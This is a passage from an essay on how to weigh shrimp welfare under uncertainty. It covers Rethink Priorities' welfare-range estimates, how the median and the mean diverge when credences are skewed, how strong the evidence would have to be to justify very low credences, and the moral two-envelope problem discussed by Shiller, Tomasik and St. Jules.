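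Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes a wider problem. When two animals differ on some measure of welfare, we cannot tell from the data whether they feel differently or show the same feeling differently. Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders. It gives only 60 per cent credence that, if the invertebrates are sentient, their welfare ranges lie within a factor of a hundred of the farmed vertebrates' ranges.

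In *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), Fischer and colleagues replaced these estimates with new ones, which they also call tentative. A commenter on Adelstein's essay who read the whole book lists three models for shrimp. The figures already allow for the chance that shrimp feel nothing.

| Model | Shrimp's welfare range | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.40 | 10% | 0.040 |
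| Simple additive | 0.066 | 60% | 0.040 |
| Neurophysiological | 0.00035 | 30% | 0.0001 |

The contributions add up to 0.08, which matches the 8 per cent that Adelstein quotes from the book. The equality model gives every sentient animal the same range as a human, so its 0.40 is the probability that shrimp are sentient. This model supplies half of the average with a tenth of the weight, while the neurophysiological model has three times as much weight and adds almost nothing.

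The commenter objects that the book gives no reason for leaving out steeper models. Squaring the neurophysiological figure, for example, would give shrimp about a ten-millionth of the human range. Another criticism is that people rarely give any model on a short list less than a few per cent, whether or not it deserves more. If we asked seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance, many would choose 20 or 200, and the average of their answers would be no evidence about gravity. This is a good reason to distrust the 8 per cent, and an equally good reason to distrust a critic who gives the equality model one chance in a thousand and cannot say why.

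### Median and mean

Someone can be almost certain that a shrimp's pain is negligible and still have a high mean estimate of how bad it is. Suppose Carl is 90 per cent sure that a shrimp's pain is a millionth as bad as a human's, and gives a 10 per cent chance that it is just as bad. His median estimate is a millionth, but his mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1, or just over 0.1.

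The median better describes what a shrimp's pain is probably like, but the mean is better for estimating how much suffering to expect, because a 10 per cent chance of agony should count as a tenth of an agony. The 2023 estimates put the median first, partly because a few extreme results can dominate a mean. That is a weakness of means, but leaving out the extreme results is safe only if they are false.

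Evidence for very faint pain barely lowers the mean estimate. Duffy tried adding a ninth model in which welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, which makes a shrimp's range a millionth of a human's. The median for shrimp fell from 0.045 to 0.029, but the mean fell only from 0.21 to 0.19.

For Carl's mean to fall below 0.001, he would have to give less than a 0.1 per cent chance that a shrimp's pain is as bad as ours. The mean is always at least as large as any given fraction multiplied by the chance that the shrimp's pain is at least that fraction of ours. He would therefore also have to give less than a 1 per cent chance that the pain is at least a tenth as bad as ours, and less than a 10 per cent chance that it is at least a hundredth as bad.

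Spreading one's confidence evenly over the possible exponents does not help. Suppose that intensity depends on the number of neurons raised to the power *k*, and that every *k* from 0 to 2 is equally likely. The median estimate, at *k* = 1, is again a millionth, but the mean is 0.036, because values of *k* near zero contribute almost all of it. Excluding every *k* below one third would lower the mean to about 0.0004, but the human evidence cannot rule those values out.

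### The chance of no feeling at all

Carl's numbers are conditional on shrimp feeling something. To allow for the possibility that they don't, he should multiply his mean by the probability that they are sentient. But if he thinks it more likely than not that shrimp feel nothing, his median is zero, however intense he believes their pain would be if they did feel it.

| Chance of no feeling | Chance of a millionth of human pain | Chance of equal pain | Median | Mean |
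|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 36% | 4% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.001 |

This makes the published median of 0.031 easy to misread. Duffy's program multiplied each simulated range by a probability of sentience, rather than setting the range to zero in the runs where shrimp felt nothing. The probability for shrimp averaged about 43 per cent, so setting those ranges to zero would have made the median zero and left the mean unchanged. The 0.031 is therefore not the most likely intensity of a shrimp's feelings. The 43 per cent is also weakly supported. The project had not studied sentience in shrimp, so Duffy borrowed the starting estimate for crabs, which combined three researchers' judgments from 2019.

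Rethink Priorities says that there is no good argument for a credence below 1 per cent that the invertebrates it studied are sentient. Someone with a 1 per cent credence that shrimp are sentient gets a mean of 0.001 if they think a sentient shrimp's pain would be, on average, a tenth as bad as ours. Someone with a 40 per cent credence has to think it would be a four-hundredth as bad to get the same mean.

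One contributor to the forum thread *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* suggests taking sentience for granted and studying the welfare range, because far more of the uncertainty lies there. The contributor compares a programme to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter with the best charities that help humans. As *k* goes from 2 to 0, the programme goes from about two millionths as cost-effective as those charities to about two million times as cost-effective. That is a trillionfold difference, whereas raising the chance of sentience from 1 to 40 per cent makes a fortyfold difference. But much of the trillionfold difference hardly affects a mean, since a millionth and a trillionth are both close to zero. The mean depends mostly on how much credence goes to pain of roughly human intensity.

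### What could justify one chance in a thousand

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that the imagined human with a simple brain is in severe pain, but only a 0.1% chance that a shrimp is. Under the symmetry principle, she cannot explain the gap by the simplicity of the shrimp's brain, because the human's brain is just as simple. She needs other evidence that distinguishes the two, and we can calculate how strong it has to be.

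A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If 80 per cent of people with some disease have a rash, and 8 per cent of people without it do, the rash has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the disease and multiplies the odds of the disease by ten. Anna's odds of severe pain are 1 to 1 for the human and 1 to 999 for the shrimp. The facts that distinguish the shrimp from the human must therefore be about a thousand times more probable if a creature's pain is mild or absent than if it is severe.

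Ten independent facts, each with a ratio of 2, would be enough, because their combined ratio would be 1,024. But many of the differences between a shrimp and a human are not independent. The shrimp's different anatomy and nerve cells largely follow from the single fact that it is a distant relative, so Anna can't count each as separate evidence.

To estimate how large a ratio shared descent might supply, suppose it makes Anna certain that the human feels something and 40 per cent sure that the shrimp does. Suppose also that if either feels anything, the chance that its pain is severe is one half. The human then has a 50 per cent chance of being in severe pain, or odds of 1 to 1, and the shrimp has a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, so descent supplies a ratio of 4. If Anna is only 10 per cent sure that the shrimp feels anything, the ratio is 19. At 1 per cent, the lowest credence that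 Rethink Priorities thinks anyone can defend, the ratio is 199, which is still only a fifth of what she needs.

She could make up the rest by arguing that a shrimp's pain, if it has any, is less likely to be severe, but distant ancestry alone doesn't show this. And if the imagined person is wired like an insect, shared descent provides almost no evidence.

A theory of consciousness could justify different estimates for the human and the shrimp, but only as far as Anna can trust the theory. Suppose she accepts one that rules out pain in shrimp, and would otherwise give severe pain the 20 per cent chance in the example. To lower her estimate to one in a thousand, she has to be 99.5 per cent sure that the theory is true. Nobody can reasonably be that sure of any existing theory, because each has so many rivals.

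Anna can also lower her estimate for the human. If she gives the human a 1 in 20 chance of severe pain, the ratio she needs falls from about 1,000 to about 50. Lowering the estimate may be the honest response if she chose even odds out of caution rather than because of evidence.

### Changing the unit

All the averages so far measure a shrimp's pain as a fraction of a human's. If we instead measure a human's pain as a multiple of a shrimp's, Carl's original credences seem to support the opposite conclusion. He is 90 per cent sure that human pain is a million times as bad as a shrimp's, and gives a 10 per cent chance that the two are equally bad, so on average human pain is about 900,000 times as bad.

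Suppose Carl can spare either one human or a thousand shrimp from an injury. Which he should help depends on whether he measures in human or shrimp units, even though his beliefs stay the same. In human units, the thousand shrimp count for about 100 humans, so he should help the shrimp. In shrimp units, the one human counts for about 900,000 shrimp, so he should help the human.

This resembles the two-envelope problem in decision theory. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one without knowing which it is. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or half of *x*, an average of 1.25*x*, so it seems that you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the mistake with envelopes that hold $10 and $20. Switching either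 gains or loses $10, so on average it gains nothing. The calculation goes wrong because *x* stands for $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

Carl's calculations have a similar flaw if the size of his unit depends on which view of shrimp is true. If a human's pain is the same on both views, human units are safe and shrimp units are not. The reverse holds if a shrimp's pain is the same on both views.

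#### Uncertainty about facts and about values

In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Tomasik imagines a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from pain. Suppose we think it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human or, because of its smaller brain, a quarter as much. On average, the two elephants are worth 1.25 times as much as the human if we measure in human units, but the human is worth 1.25 times as much as the two elephants if we measure in elephant units.

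Tomasik thinks this problem is solvable if we are uncertain only about facts. Suppose we have decided to measure pleasure by the firing of certain neurons, and we have counted the firing in humans but not yet in elephants. Because we know the human amount, we can average the possible elephant amounts in human units. But if we are unsure which measure to care about, we are averaging two moral views, each with its own scale. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a thousand doesn't change its recommendations, but it can change which option has the highest average. Tomasik proposes a moral parliament, in which we imagine each view as a faction that bargains with the others over how to use our resources.

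Carl's mean of 0.1 makes sense only if he is uncertain about a fact. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues that this kind of uncertainty is factual. We care about our own suffering because of how it feels, and learning that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would not change how much it seems to matter. Theories about neurons are competing guesses about how much other animals feel something like what we already know from our own experience. Shiller likewise says that learning the true ratio of human to chicken suffering should not make a migraine feel any better or worse. If someone instead holds the shrimp's pain fixed and then discovers that shrimp feel as much as we do, they have to conclude that our own pain is a million times milder than they thought.

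The chance that shrimp feel nothing creates another problem for measuring pain in shrimp units. That possibility adds zero to the average when shrimp pain is measured in human units, but measuring human pain in shrimp units then requires dividing by zero, so average human pain becomes infinite or undefined. St. Jules concludes that such a unit could not guide anyone's decisions.

#### The view from the other side

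Commenters on Shiller's essay object that aliens could reason the same way. If humans and aliens are equally unsure about each other, each side uses its own pain as the unit of measurement and concludes that the other side matters more on average. A human and an alien who could each save only one creature would both save a member of the other's species, which seems absurd.

One commenter, Lukas Finnveden, describes how this could make someone lose money. Imagine a man who has lost all memory of what pain and pleasure are like, and who thinks that an alien may matter twice as much as a human, equally, or half as much. He has no reason to favour either, so someone could persuade him to help humans by paying him a penny. Once he has felt pain, he will measure how much each matters in human units and pay two pennies to switch to the aliens. He will do this whatever the pain turns out to be like,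 so he is certain from the start to lose money.

Shiller replies that this man's beliefs could not have been as balanced as they look. Suppose a human's pain might be either 50 or 100 on some absolute scale, and so might an alien's. If the man learns that human pain is 100, he can rule out that the alien's is twice as bad, so learning about his own pain should change his credences about the ratio. This reply seems right, and it means that Carl's credences of 90 and 10 per cent must already take account of how bad human pain is. That is hard to do, because we know what our pain feels like but not whether it is strong or weak compared with the pains that other creatures could have.

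St. Jules admits that human pain isn't a perfectly fixed unit either. He is unsure how some of his own pains compare, and an average based on one might differ from an average based on another. He proposes doing the calculation separately for each pain and then using something like a moral parliament. This problem is probably small compared with a possible millionfold gap between humans and shrimp.

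A larger difficulty is whether a shrimp's pain is the same kind of thing as ours. Shiller warns against naively accepting the published ranges for very distant species. He also finds the view that facts alone cannot settle what counts as suffering more plausible for insects than for chickens. The case for human units is therefore weakest for the animals whose pain is most in dispute. If Tomasik is right about those animals, Carl cannot learn how bad their pain is from an average in any unit. He could still give a tenth of the seats in a moral parliament to the view that shrimp suffer as much as we do, and its influence there would not depend on the unit. Anna would give that view one seat in a thousand, and she would still need to justify so small a share.
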